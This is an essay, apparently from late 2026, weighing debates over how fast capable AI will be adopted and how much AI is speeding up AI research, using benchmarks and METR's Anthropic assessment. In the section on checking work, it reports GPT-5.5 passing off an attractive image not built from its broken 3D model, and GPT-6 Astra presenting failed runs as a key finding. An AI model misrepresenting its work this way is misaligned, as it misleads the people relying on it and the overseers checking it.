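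In a 2025 podcast, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI said that firms could shorten the lag before AI is a complete substitute by asking the AI to build any missing "scaffold", the software that connects a model to its work. They also discussed people who try AI once, find that it fails, and don't come back after it improves. OpenAI could have ChatGPT review each user's past activity and tell them when a new model could help. One of the two expected people to use any new ability within a year or two, and possibly within months.

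They disagreed about whether people would keep checking the AI's work. One expected companies to insist that engineers review code, because nobody wants software that only an AI understands. The other thought reviewers would soon start approving everything, after reporting a few mistakes and finding that the AI had been right. A competitor would then drop the reviewers and charge less, or an investor would buy the company and fire them.

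That second prediction is plausible for products whose faults customers would notice quickly, but less so for a bridge design or an audit, where a fault may stay hidden for years. And if a firm asks AI to build the scaffold, an agent can write the code that connects it to the payroll system, but someone at the firm still has to decide whether to let it see everyone's salary.

### Patel's argument and where it leads

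In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) thinks that an AI as capable as a person would be easier to take on than a person. It could read all of a firm's messages and documents in minutes and immediately pick up what the firm's other AI workers had learned. Patel also compares hiring people to what economists call a lemons market, in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Employers can't easily tell which applicants are good, and a bad hire is expensive. With AI, a firm could avoid this problem by vetting one model and then running as many copies as it liked. Patel also quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled, enterprising immigrants manage to join an economy immediately, and says that AGI will be able to do whatever they do.

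Patel put this to Anthropic's chief executive two months later, in *Dario Amodei*. He said that hiring people is a hassle, yet firms do it all the time and pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages. If AI could do the same work with less trouble, firms would already be buying it on a similar scale. He therefore called blaming diffusion "cope" and argued that firms don't use more AI because it can't do the work.

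If capable AI would spread quickly, as this argument holds, then the normal-technology view is wrong to expect a lag of decades after AGI arrives. Slow adoption is then also evidence that current AI isn't that capable, which counts against the view that AGI is almost here and customers are just slow to adopt it. Patel accepted both conclusions. In December 2025 he expected AGI, which he defined roughly as AI able to automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs, within a decade or two. He remarked that models keep getting more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict.

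He supports this by comparing the revenue of AI companies with the earnings of knowledge workers, which he says are four orders of magnitude higher. The difference between tens of billions of dollars and tens of trillions is three orders of magnitude, but a thousandfold gap is still hard to explain by slow corporate purchasing.

Patel's inference from slow adoption is much safer for models that have been on sale for a while than for the newest ones. If capable AI takes a year to spread, modest use in December 2026 is evidence about the models of December 2025, because firms haven't had time to react to later ones. This lag hardly matters when capability changes slowly, but in 2026 the best score on one test of freelance work rose about sixfold in less than a year.

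Some of the advantages he lists are also smaller than they sound. A law firm can't let a copy working for one client share what it learned with a copy working for that client's opponent. A firm that vets a model has to vet its replacement too, and developers now replace models several times a year. If the vetting misses a flaw, every copy has it, whereas human employees seldom all make the same mistake at once.

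Comparing AI workers to immigrants is less helpful than Byrnes suggests. An already skilled surgeon who moves to the United States usually has to pass American exams and repeat years of hospital training before being allowed to operate. AI workers will probably face the same obstacle in the same professions, so the comparison supports rapid adoption mostly in jobs that don't need a licence.

### How a large company buys Claude Code

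Amodei replied that diffusion is real and isn't only due to the models' limitations. He chose Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as an example because it faces so few obstacles to adoption. It is very easy to set up, and he said a developer at a large company has no reason not to start using it as quickly as one at a startup. Yet individual enthusiasts and young startups adopt each new product many months before, say, a large company that sells food.

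A large company's lawyers have to review the purchase of Claude Code, the product has to pass security and compliance checks, and somebody has to set it up for every user. The company's leaders, who may be far from the AI industry, have to work out what Claude Code is, why it would make the company more productive, and whether to spend $50 million on it. They then have to explain the decision to people two levels below them and plan how to roll the product out to 3,000 developers. Amodei said Anthropic has conversations like this every day.

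After the purchase, someone may still have to change security permissions before an agent can do anything useful, or rewrite an old program that checks software before release. Amodei said that the model can do the rewriting but that a person has to tell it to.

His figures help explain why companies tolerate the delay. A budget of $50 million for 3,000 developers is about $17,000 each. If that covers a year, and a developer costs the company $200,000 a year, the purchase pays for itself once it makes the developers about 8 percent more productive. A 20 percent gain would be worth $120 million a year, or $70 million after paying for the product, so each month of delay would cost about $6 million. An AI that did the developers' entire job for the same $50 million would save $550 million a year. Each month of delay would then cost about $46 million, giving executives a much stronger reason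 to hurry the lawyers.

Amodei said that this already happens to some extent, and that many companies take shortcuts in their usual purchasing process because Claude Code is so productive. Purchases should therefore take less time as AI gets more valuable, as Patel would expect, but Amodei doubts that the delay will disappear. He said that even a "country of geniuses in a data center" would not be an "infinitely compelling product".

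Buying Claude Code for the first time is also more like setting up a personnel department than hiring an employee. A company settled the legal questions about employing people long ago, so its lawyers don't revisit them with each hire. Similarly, once it has approved an AI supplier and decided what its agents may see, it can add the thousandth agent much faster than the first. A company could therefore take a year or two to adopt its first agents and still add more very quickly afterwards.

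Patel accepted that purchasing could cause a slight slowdown, but he objected to the claim that the abilities are already there and that, except for diffusion, "we're basically at AGI". Amodei said he didn't believe that either. He told Patel that if the country of geniuses existed, "we would know it", and so would everyone in Washington, though perhaps not people in rural areas.

This concession settles a good part of the argument between them. Amodei uses diffusion to explain why a food company is months behind a startup and why AI companies' revenue might lag behind their models, but not why the economy of early 2026 looked much like that of 2025. His test also makes it hard for a company to establish that AGI has arrived just by announcing it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the newsletter Latent Space reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, was saying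 that AGI had arrived. A month later, Epoch AI found that the model couldn't do the ordinary work of Epoch's staff unaided. If reasonable people can still disagree about this, the country of geniuses isn't here by Amodei's standard.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Patel's best example of a job that AI can't easily take over comes from a dinner with an AI researcher and a biologist. The biologist said her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model to do it.

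Patel accepts that a model could learn to identify macrophages in slides. But it would need examples from the particular laboratory that prepared them, and the next small task would need a different set. Building a training programme for each task wouldn't be worthwhile. He argues that human workers are valuable because they can learn such things from a colleague's explanation or their own attempts. He thinks most jobs involve a hundred small judgements a day that differ between firms and even from day to day.

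Amodei answered with the example of programming, where he said customers complain about many things, but seldom that Claude Code hasn't spent a year at their company. Patel thought this was because a company's code already contains most of what a new programmer has to learn, and few other jobs leave such a complete record. Amodei replied that reading the code does for the model what six months on the job does for a person. A model can take in about a million words at once, which he said would take him days or weeks to read.

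If they are both right, firms will find it easy to take on AI for work that people have documented, and hard for other work. Firms can document more of their work by recording meetings, keeping the reasons for decisions and turning a manager's taste into written instructions. But this means redesigning work to suit AI, which firms were supposed to be able to skip, and it takes up the time of the employees who know the most.

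Giving a model documents is a weaker answer to Patel's example of a video editor, who improves over months. Patel has tried for years to build AI tools for simpler, text-only tasks, such as choosing the best clips from a transcript. He said the models do about a seven-out-of-ten job and he can't coach them to improve as he could an employee, so he still hires people. Amodei suggested letting models take in far more text at once, so that months of feedback could fit, and called this an engineering problem. Patel pointed out that models get worse at using very long inputs, and Amodei said developers could fix this by training them on longer ones.

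Later evidence favours Patel. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described EBR-bench, a test in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*. Epoch saw little evidence that they learn from experience. The test isolates the ability in question, because a person who plays the same game many times gets better at it, though a board game differs from office work. Patel guessed in December 2025 that human-level learning on the job might take another 5 to 10 years, much longer than Amodei's one or two.

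An AI worker improves when its developer releases a better model. But the new model will be better at editing in general, and will have no more information than the old one about what Patel's audience likes. For some employers, the general improvement will be worth more than experience in the particular job, especially where turnover is high and a human seldom stays long enough to become an expert.

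Replacing one person with an AI can also do little to speed up work that many people share. Suppose a project passes through ten people, and at each step it waits two days in a queue and then takes one day of work. The project takes 30 days. An AI that replaces one of the ten and does that part instantly, with no queue, saves three days. To finish in an afternoon, the firm has to replace all ten or change the process so that fewer people handle the project.

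Replacing one clerk with an AI may change little, just as replacing a steam engine with an electric motor changed little until owners rebuilt their factories. Patel and Erdil, who wrote together about fully automated firms, think the largest advantages come from things no human firm can do, such as copying a whole successful team or having one mind follow everything that happens in the company. An existing firm would have to change almost completely to get those advantages, so a new firm is more likely to have them first.

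The comparison is limited because a factory that replaced one steam engine with one electric motor had roughly the same power as before, while a firm that can hire AI can have ten times as many workers. Erdil's forecast of explosive growth depends mainly on having many more workers, much less on organising them better. If AI were a true substitute for human workers, firms could therefore grow a lot with their old structures.

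### What agents could do on their own in 2026

*Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, comes closest to measuring whether someone could hire an AI for a job. Each task is a real freelance project, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. The 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. An agent succeeds at a project only if human judges find its work at least as good as what a paid professional delivered.

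In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six of the projects, or 2.5 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded on 38, or 15.8 percent. If the odds of success rose by the same factor over the next nine months, the rate would be above half by spring 2027. But some of the improvement came from giving agents better tools, including a second agent that criticises the first one's work, and such gains may not repeat.

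Hiring the agent is a bad deal at a 15.8 percent success rate. The testers capped Fable 5's spending at $150 per project. If it spent the full amount every time, each success would cost about $950, compared with $600 for the average freelancer, and the client would still have to look through about five failures to find it. The success rate and the cost can both change quickly. At a 50 percent success rate, the same budget would mean $300 per success.

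The center also found that agents succeeded about as often on the long freelance projects as on the short ones. They took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours, but failed at things a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music. METR's best-known measure of AI progress rates a model by the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete. This is based on the assumption that agents do worse on longer tasks. Patel had told Erdil and Besiroglu that this length was doubling about every seven months, which suggested that AI could do month-long or even year-long tasks by 2030. Given the freelance results, a model's record on long programming tasks doesn't show how much of an ordinary remote job it can do.

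Scores on other tests are much higher. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, on which the best model scored 75.5 percent. Models have also become better at operating a computer, which Amodei described in February as one of the things blocking deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. The company's previous model scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. In programming, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described in June an AI that worked for 19 days without human help on a single task from a test called MirrorCode, at a cost of $2,600. The best model solved 56 percent of the tasks in that test.

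In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) explain why even very high scores on such tests wouldn't mean that AI could do whole jobs. They reviewed the freelance test, Mercor's test and a similar one from OpenAI, and found that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Somebody has already worked out what the client wants and collected the files, work that may take up much of an employee's week in a real job.

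Epoch AI tried to get closer to a real job by testing AI on its own staff's work. Anson Ho's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, February 2026) describes a first attempt, in which the AI failed every task. In the autumn version, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

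| Test | Work | Best result | Model and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 15.8% of projects as good as a professional's | Fable 5, July 2026 |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, law and consulting tasks | 75.5% | Sonnet 5.5, September 2026 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| MirrorCode | Large programming tasks | 56% of tasks solved | Opus 4.7, June 2026 |
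| Epoch's own work | Research, writing and design | 65% of requirements met | Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026 |

Hong and her colleagues stress that 65 percent is a failure. If an employee had submitted any of those pieces of work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that anyone could run. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of these newer models met the standard for an employee.

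Epoch had already removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. This is a small example of what Patel predicts. People kept doing the task while the AI was nearly good enough, then handed it over within months once it was good enough. But Epoch is a research group whose staff follow AI closely, so it should be among the fastest adopters.

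Software engineers report much more success. *Latent Space*, whose writers had early access to GPT-6 Astra and tried it on every practical task they could think of, called it one of a new class of models that are fully capable AI engineers. This needn't conflict with Epoch's results, since software is the field where the knowledge needed is in files and a program can test the work. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

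When Patel raised that study, Amodei answered that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself. He estimated that coding models were speeding up its work by 15 to 20 percent overall, up from about 5 percent six months earlier. METR's study is out of date because it used tools from early 2025. When METR tried to repeat it with later tools, so many developers avoided doing tasks without AI that METR no longer trusted the results. Their reluctance is some evidence that the tools had become useful, but not that they could do the job alone.

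Amodei distinguished between writing code and replacing engineers. He called writing 90 percent of the lines of code a very weak criterion. Doing 90 percent of an engineer's tasks, including testing and writing memos, is much harder, and even an AI that did all of today's tasks could leave engineers with new work at a higher level. He still expects demand for engineers to fall by 90 percent eventually. These distinctions are useful for checking claims about drop-in workers, because a company can truthfully report that AI writes nearly all its code while still employing all its programmers.

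A shortage of AI agents is unlikely to be the obstacle. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly two billion agents that could soon exist, about half the number of people who work. Stewart assumes that the agents run on cheap models, whereas the results in the table come mostly from expensive ones.

### Who checks the work, and who installs it

An employer is already responsible for most of what its employees do at work, so taking responsibility for an AI is less new than it sounds. Whether the employer can find the mistakes matters more. In the freelance test, a client wanted a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on it. Someone who looked only at the picture would have been satisfied. In Epoch's test,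 GPT-6 Astra set up an experiment so badly that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

People make such mistakes too, and some cheat. But a manager usually learns which employees to trust, and can ask them what happened. Erdil told Patel that AI would make this easier, because a firm could give its AI workers the preferences it wants but can only select among human workers. The bathroom picture is a reason to doubt that firms can control AI workers' preferences yet.

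Using another AI as the checker doesn't solve the problem either. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its results on older models matched those of human judges. On GPT-5.5, the automated judge accepted 17.9 percent of the projects, while people had accepted about 6 percent. To catch the fake picture, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, and the center says agents are still worst at operating such programs. This counts against the prediction by one of the two Epoch researchers that human review will soon be pointless. Human review may become pointless in programming, where automatic tests catch many errors, well before it does in architecture.

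AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have responded to these difficulties by employing "forward-deployed engineers", a role that the software company Palantir made popular. These engineers work closely with a customer, sometimes in its offices, to find out which tasks a model could do, connect it to the customer's data and build tests that show whether it works. A firm doesn't need a team of engineers to put a new accountant to work. The use of these engineers is good evidence that firms can't yet take on AI as they take on people, and that in 2026 AI still sells more like business software, which customers have long paid consultants to install.

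Patel could argue that these engineers make up for abilities the model lacks, since much of their work is telling it things that a new employee would find out by asking around. Narayanan could argue that they are doing the slow work of adaptation he describes. Both can be true, but the engineers also make that work faster. An engineer who has connected a model to one insurer's claims system will need less time at the next, and can use the model to write most of the code.

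If AI companies need fewer engineers to install agents for each new customer as the models improve, agents are getting closer to being drop-in workers. If the companies keep hiring these engineers in proportion to their sales, the supply of people who can install AI will limit how fast it spreads, however many copies of the models the companies can run.

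## Whether AI research inside laboratories makes wider adoption unnecessary

An AI company can use its own newest model without a purchasing review or a forward-deployed engineer. Its staff built the model and can use it months before any customer, and much of their work is programming, which AI agents do best. Kokotajlo answers the adoption argument by saying that AI can reach superintelligence with the laboratories as its only important users.

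Kokotajlo described the sequence to Narayanan on the Limitless Podcast. The companies automate coding, which speeds up their research and lets them build AI that can do all of AI research. Research then goes faster still, and they reach superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, this happens during 2027, and AI spreads through the economy and the new factories go up only in 2028. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the companies plan to automate their own research before law or any other profession. On this account, most people will still be doing their jobs much as they do today when the AIs become superintelligent.

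Both men expect an ordinary 2027, so flat productivity figures for that year wouldn't contradict Kokotajlo's forecast. He would be wrong about the lag if a company built superintelligence and the economy still looked ordinary three years later. Before then, the useful evidence is how fast research is going inside the companies, which control most of that evidence.

(Anyone checking who said what in the debate should avoid the transcript published by Bankless, which swaps the two speakers' names.)

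### Where the 25-fold speed-up comes from

*AI 2027* assumes that AI research will go about 25 times faster once a company has a superhuman AI researcher, meaning one slightly better than the best human researchers. At that speed, a year of normal progress would take about two weeks. Kokotajlo called the calculation behind this figure hasty.

Suppose the AI researchers think 30 times as fast as people. The company's chips are no faster than before, so for each month of work the AIs experience, they have only a thirtieth of the usual computing power for experiments. The forecasters asked researchers at AI companies how much slower their work would go with less computing power, and adjusted the 30-fold speedup for that slowdown. They also looked through the research process for places where AIs could save time, and added up the gains. Then they combined the results and lowered the total to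 be cautious.

The net gain depends heavily on the answer to the survey question. It is tenfold if losing 97 percent of their chips would make researchers three times slower, but only threefold if it would make them ten times slower. A 25-fold gain from this method alone would require researchers to be only 1.2 times slower, which is hard to believe, so a good part of that gain presumably comes from the other savings, such as choosing better experiments. The researchers were also guessing about conditions that none of them had worked under.

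### Where the one-year estimate comes from

Kokotajlo's estimate of about a year from superintelligence to a fully automated economy is based instead on how fast the United States converted its economy in the Second World War, when car companies switched to making aircraft. He assumed that superintelligences would manage a similar conversion three to five times faster than people did, which would shorten a five-year war effort to between 12 and 20 months.

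Kokotajlo bases the multiplier on the gap between the best people in a field and ordinary professionals. He argues that if people were close to a hard limit, the best of them would be bunched just below it. He told Narayanan that SpaceX makes progress about five times faster than Boeing, and that he expected a similar gap between superintelligence and SpaceX. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he supposed that Elon Musk is twice as fast as other leading industrialists and that a superintelligence would be at least twice as fast as Musk. That would make it at least four times as fast as the other industrialists, and he guessed "maybe" five.

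The estimate also assumes cooperative governments. Kokotajlo expects the US to fear losing to China, and the president to help AI companies by cutting regulations and setting up special economic zones. The companies would buy car factories, or partner with their owners, and convert them to make robots. At first they would also hire millions of people, including some who know nothing about construction. A superintelligence would watch through each worker's phone and explain where every part goes. When Luisa Rodriguez asked how much lobbying, regulation and slow learning would delay this, Kokotajlo answered "Enormously" and said that was why it would take a whole year.

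World War II is a reasonable precedent for a rapid increase in robot production. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, and the economy grew by 17 to 19 percent a year from 1941 to 1943. That is just short of explosive growth, and it happened without any AI. However, the economy had a lot of slack at the start, since about one worker in seven was unemployed in 1940.

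The wartime mobilization is a much weaker precedent for a fully automated economy. At the peak of the war, the US devoted around 40 percent of its output to the military, while schools, shops and hospitals worked much as before. The country made far more of a few things that engineers already knew how to make. The same is true of Kokotajlo's more recent example, Ukraine, which he says now produces several million drones a year, up from perhaps a few hundred at the start of its war with Russia. Full automation would also require learning how to run schools and courts without people, which neither country had to do.

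Some of the gap between SpaceX and Boeing also comes from factors that a superintelligence wouldn't reproduce through intelligence alone. SpaceX attracted unusually driven engineers, and for years its older rivals had government contracts that covered their costs however long the work took.

### The surgeon and the hospital

Narayanan replied that one surgeon may be much faster than another, but surgery is only a small part of what a hospital does. If an operation takes two hours of a three-day stay, a surgeon who works twice as fast saves the patient one hour out of 72. He recalled that people once expected the internet to make knowledge work ten times more productive, because nobody would have to visit a library to look up a fact. But looking up facts was only one step in the work, and other steps became the bottleneck. He expects the slowest task to limit each job and, as Cowen argues,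 the least productive sector to limit the economy.

Kokotajlo replied that he had compared whole companies. SpaceX has to design, test and buy things, install equipment and debug an assembly line that never works the first time. If it still builds rockets five times faster, the factor of five already accounts for the delays these bottlenecks cause. He added that a good manager can often find a way around a bottleneck.

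This is a good reply to the surgeon example, because Kokotajlo is in effect comparing two hospitals. But SpaceX was fast when few other firms were trying to be, so it could buy steel, electricity and machine tools from suppliers that had plenty to sell. If every manufacturer tried to expand fivefold at once, they would compete for the same transformers and machine tools, and most would have to wait.

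Narayanan saw another inconsistency. Kokotajlo had accepted that AI might end up only slightly better than the best people at a task like writing, yet his estimate depended on AI being far better than them. Kokotajlo said the size of the gap depends on the field. He thinks the best researchers are orders of magnitude more productive than typical ones, while the best plumber may be only twice as fast as an ordinary one.

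The wartime starting point explains most of the difference between Kokotajlo's and Narayanan's estimates. The multiplier matters less, despite the time they spent on it. Without it, Kokotajlo's method still gives a lag of about five years, far below the decades Narayanan expects. A lag of a few years is plausible for a large part of industry if governments treat AI as they treated the war, which Narayanan thinks they shouldn't do. Otherwise, peacetime history is the better guide.

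### The first explosive effect and the last job

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, gave a reason to care less about the average lag. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published by the magazine *Asterisk*, she and Narayanan realized they were asking almost opposite questions. Narayanan was asking how long AI will take to reach every job. That depends on the slowest adopters, who will probably be in medicine, law and other heavily regulated work. Cotra was asking where AI will first have explosive consequences, which could occur in a single place.

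Adoption lags determine only when AI takes over the last job. If some hospitals refuse to use AI until 2055, they delay full automation until then, but they don't delay an AI company that automates its research in 2027, or a criminal who uses AI. Cotra pointed out that regulation and customers' preferences hold back harmful uses less than helpful ones. The worry is that companies will apply AI almost entirely to building better AI, so most of its effects on everyone else will arrive late and close together.

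Narayanan agreed that this was a key disagreement. He predicted that the impact on the rest of the world would be gradual "no matter what happens inside AI companies". He accepted that society faces massive risks before full automation, and thought it was in a terrible position on pandemics. But he said that society would be in that position even without AI, and that it is unclear how much AI adds to the danger.

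Cotra's distinction shows which forecasts the adoption argument can support, though it doesn't show that an explosive first use is coming. Cowen's estimate of economic growth depends on how the whole economy uses AI, so slow adoption by hospitals and universities supports it. A forecast about losing control of AI may depend on what happens in two or three companies, in which case evidence about hospitals is nearly irrelevant.

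### Whether the outside world sets a speed limit

Narayanan argues that the outside world limits how fast companies can develop AI at all. If he is right, the laboratory-first sequence fails. An agent that books travel, for example, has to deal with real airlines' websites and customers' odd requests, and it learns from its failures. Developers have to wait for those failures to happen, and few customers want to experience them. Narayanan doesn't think programmers will always have to write special code for every unusual case, but he expects agents to learn to handle such cases mostly by doing real tasks inside real organisations.

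Narayanan had found research agents more useful than shopping agents, even though both take many steps on their own. He thinks the consequences of mistakes explain a lot about which agents work. A user who finds an error in a report from OpenAI's Deep Research can ignore that part, but a shopping agent may have spent the user's money by the time anyone notices a mistake.

By this reasoning, AI research should be one of the easiest kinds of work to automate. A failed experiment wastes some computing time, tests can catch many coding mistakes within minutes, and the company can experiment on itself without persuading a customer. The speed limit would hardly affect the early part of Kokotajlo's sequence. It would matter at the end, because his superintelligence has to outperform people at operating in the world as well as at research. In Cotra's version, companies might train a very general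 and reliable system almost entirely on simulations and their own internal work, then release it before weaker systems have prepared the economy for it.

Much therefore depends on whether skills learned in cheap, safe settings transfer to expensive, messy ones. Narayanan told Cotra that significant generalisation from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would be "very much a point against" the speed limit. Cotra then described a hypothetical agent that was reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, but so slow and expensive that nobody could sell it. Narayanan said this would be very persuasive, because he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long.

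Cotra's last proposal was a scenario in which outsiders could see AI systems rapidly gaining authority inside AI companies across many kinds of work, reaching the level of team leader, deciding what to buy and moving significant sums of money. Narayanan said this would be really strong evidence and would substantially change his views. His answer is in some tension with his claim that the rest of the world will change gradually whatever happens inside AI companies. Perhaps the best way to reconcile them is that an AI company is also an organisation, so if one can hand over much of its management to AI within a year or two, it becomes harder to argue that organisations in general need decades.

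### What the two camps agreed in 2025

In July 2025, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, attended a two-day workshop with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to everyone's surprise, found none. Carlini then drafted a joint article, which both camps revised and published in Asterisk that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

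The article defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both camps agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that things would not be normal at all if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful.

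This concession means that their forecast of decades rests on their view that no company can build strong AGI in a laboratory, not on how slowly firms would adopt an AI that could do everything. They think strong AGI depends on the environment as well as the system and requires feedback from the real world. They expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Eli Lifland's was 2035 and Larsen's was 2033. Everyone expected the world of early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025.

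Both camps also predicted that automating part of AI research would speed up the whole, but not dramatically, because another part would become the bottleneck. This is Narayanan's surgeon argument applied to the laboratories, and Kokotajlo endorsed it. A month later, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in significant part because the forecasters had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Evidence from 2026 suggests that they changed their minds too quickly.

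The two sides haven't moved much closer since. In a later interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo said that in his scenario AI becomes so important that everything else gets "steamrolled", and the history of the world becomes the history of AI. In June 2026, Kapoor was still arguing that better models don't necessarily lead to more use. Both could be right for some time, because Kapoor was describing AI's customers, while Kokotajlo was describing the companies that make the models.

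### How much AI was speeding up AI research in 2026

The most important evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for 11 weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

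METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The published measurement uses an index that combines many benchmark scores, including scores from unreleased models. Progress on this index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

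METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Lifland and colleagues calculated that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, which put this acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. This is odd because AI's measurable abilities had been advancing more slowly than the scenario predicted. Either weaker AI speeds up research more than Kokotajlo and his colleagues had assumed, or METR's estimate is too high.

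There are good reasons for caution. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Benchmarks also consist largely of tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

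Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, finds the timing suspicious because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company in that position benefits if investors think its research is accelerating. But Anthropic's earlier public statement understated the speedup. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said in August that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

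Anthropic also had a reason to stay below two, because its safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

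Other estimates are hard to compare with METR's, because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it measures | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| METR's developer study, early 2026 | Programmers' work with AI | 1.04–1.2 times |
| Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | Staff's own estimates | 4 times |
| Ryan Greenblatt, by August 2026 | All labour in AI research | 1.7 times |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Coding at AI companies | 2 times |
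| METR, November 2026 | Progress in Anthropic's models | About 2 times |
| Anthropic staff, informally, autumn 2026 | Their own work with internal models | About 12 times |

The AI Futures Project treated METR's developer study, which keen users of AI tended to avoid, as close to a lower bound on the speed-up from AI. Staff surveys may overstate the speed-up. In May, METR (2026) objected to one that Anthropic had used in an earlier risk report, citing its small sample, its framing and the fact that people find it hard to judge their own speed. Even well-informed people had expected a smaller speed-up than METR found. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted an overall speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

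### From faster researchers to faster progress

Cotra explains how staff could be working ten times faster while the models improve only twice as fast. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If each contributed half of past progress, and only algorithmic progress has sped up, it has to triple for the overall rate to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Tripling that rate then takes nine times the labour.

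Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times at the start of the acceleration, then raises it to roughly ten because each discovery uses up an easy idea and makes the next one harder. That is close to the 12 that staff report, though both numbers are uncertain. By the same rule, Kokotajlo's 25-fold research speed-up would require 625 times the labour. In theory, a million AI researchers would supply that many times over, but he accepts that working in parallel brings massive diminishing returns.

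The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 describes agents that write code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. If AI didn't help with those decisions at all, and everything else took no time, researchers could reach the tenfold speed-up that Cotra's calculation suggests only if the decisions had previously taken up a tenth of their day or less. That seems low for a job that involves so much deciding what to try. Either AI already helps a good deal with the decisions, or the speed-up is less than tenfold.

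Thomas Kwa of METR has made a related argument about code, though some colleagues disagree with it. A company can produce far more code without making discoveries much faster, because it may be testing many more ideas without finding good ones more often. If half of a researcher's time went to non-coding work that AI couldn't speed up, even instant coding would only double the pace. So Anthropic's statement in May that Claude had written 80 percent of its merged code is weak evidence about the pace of its research.

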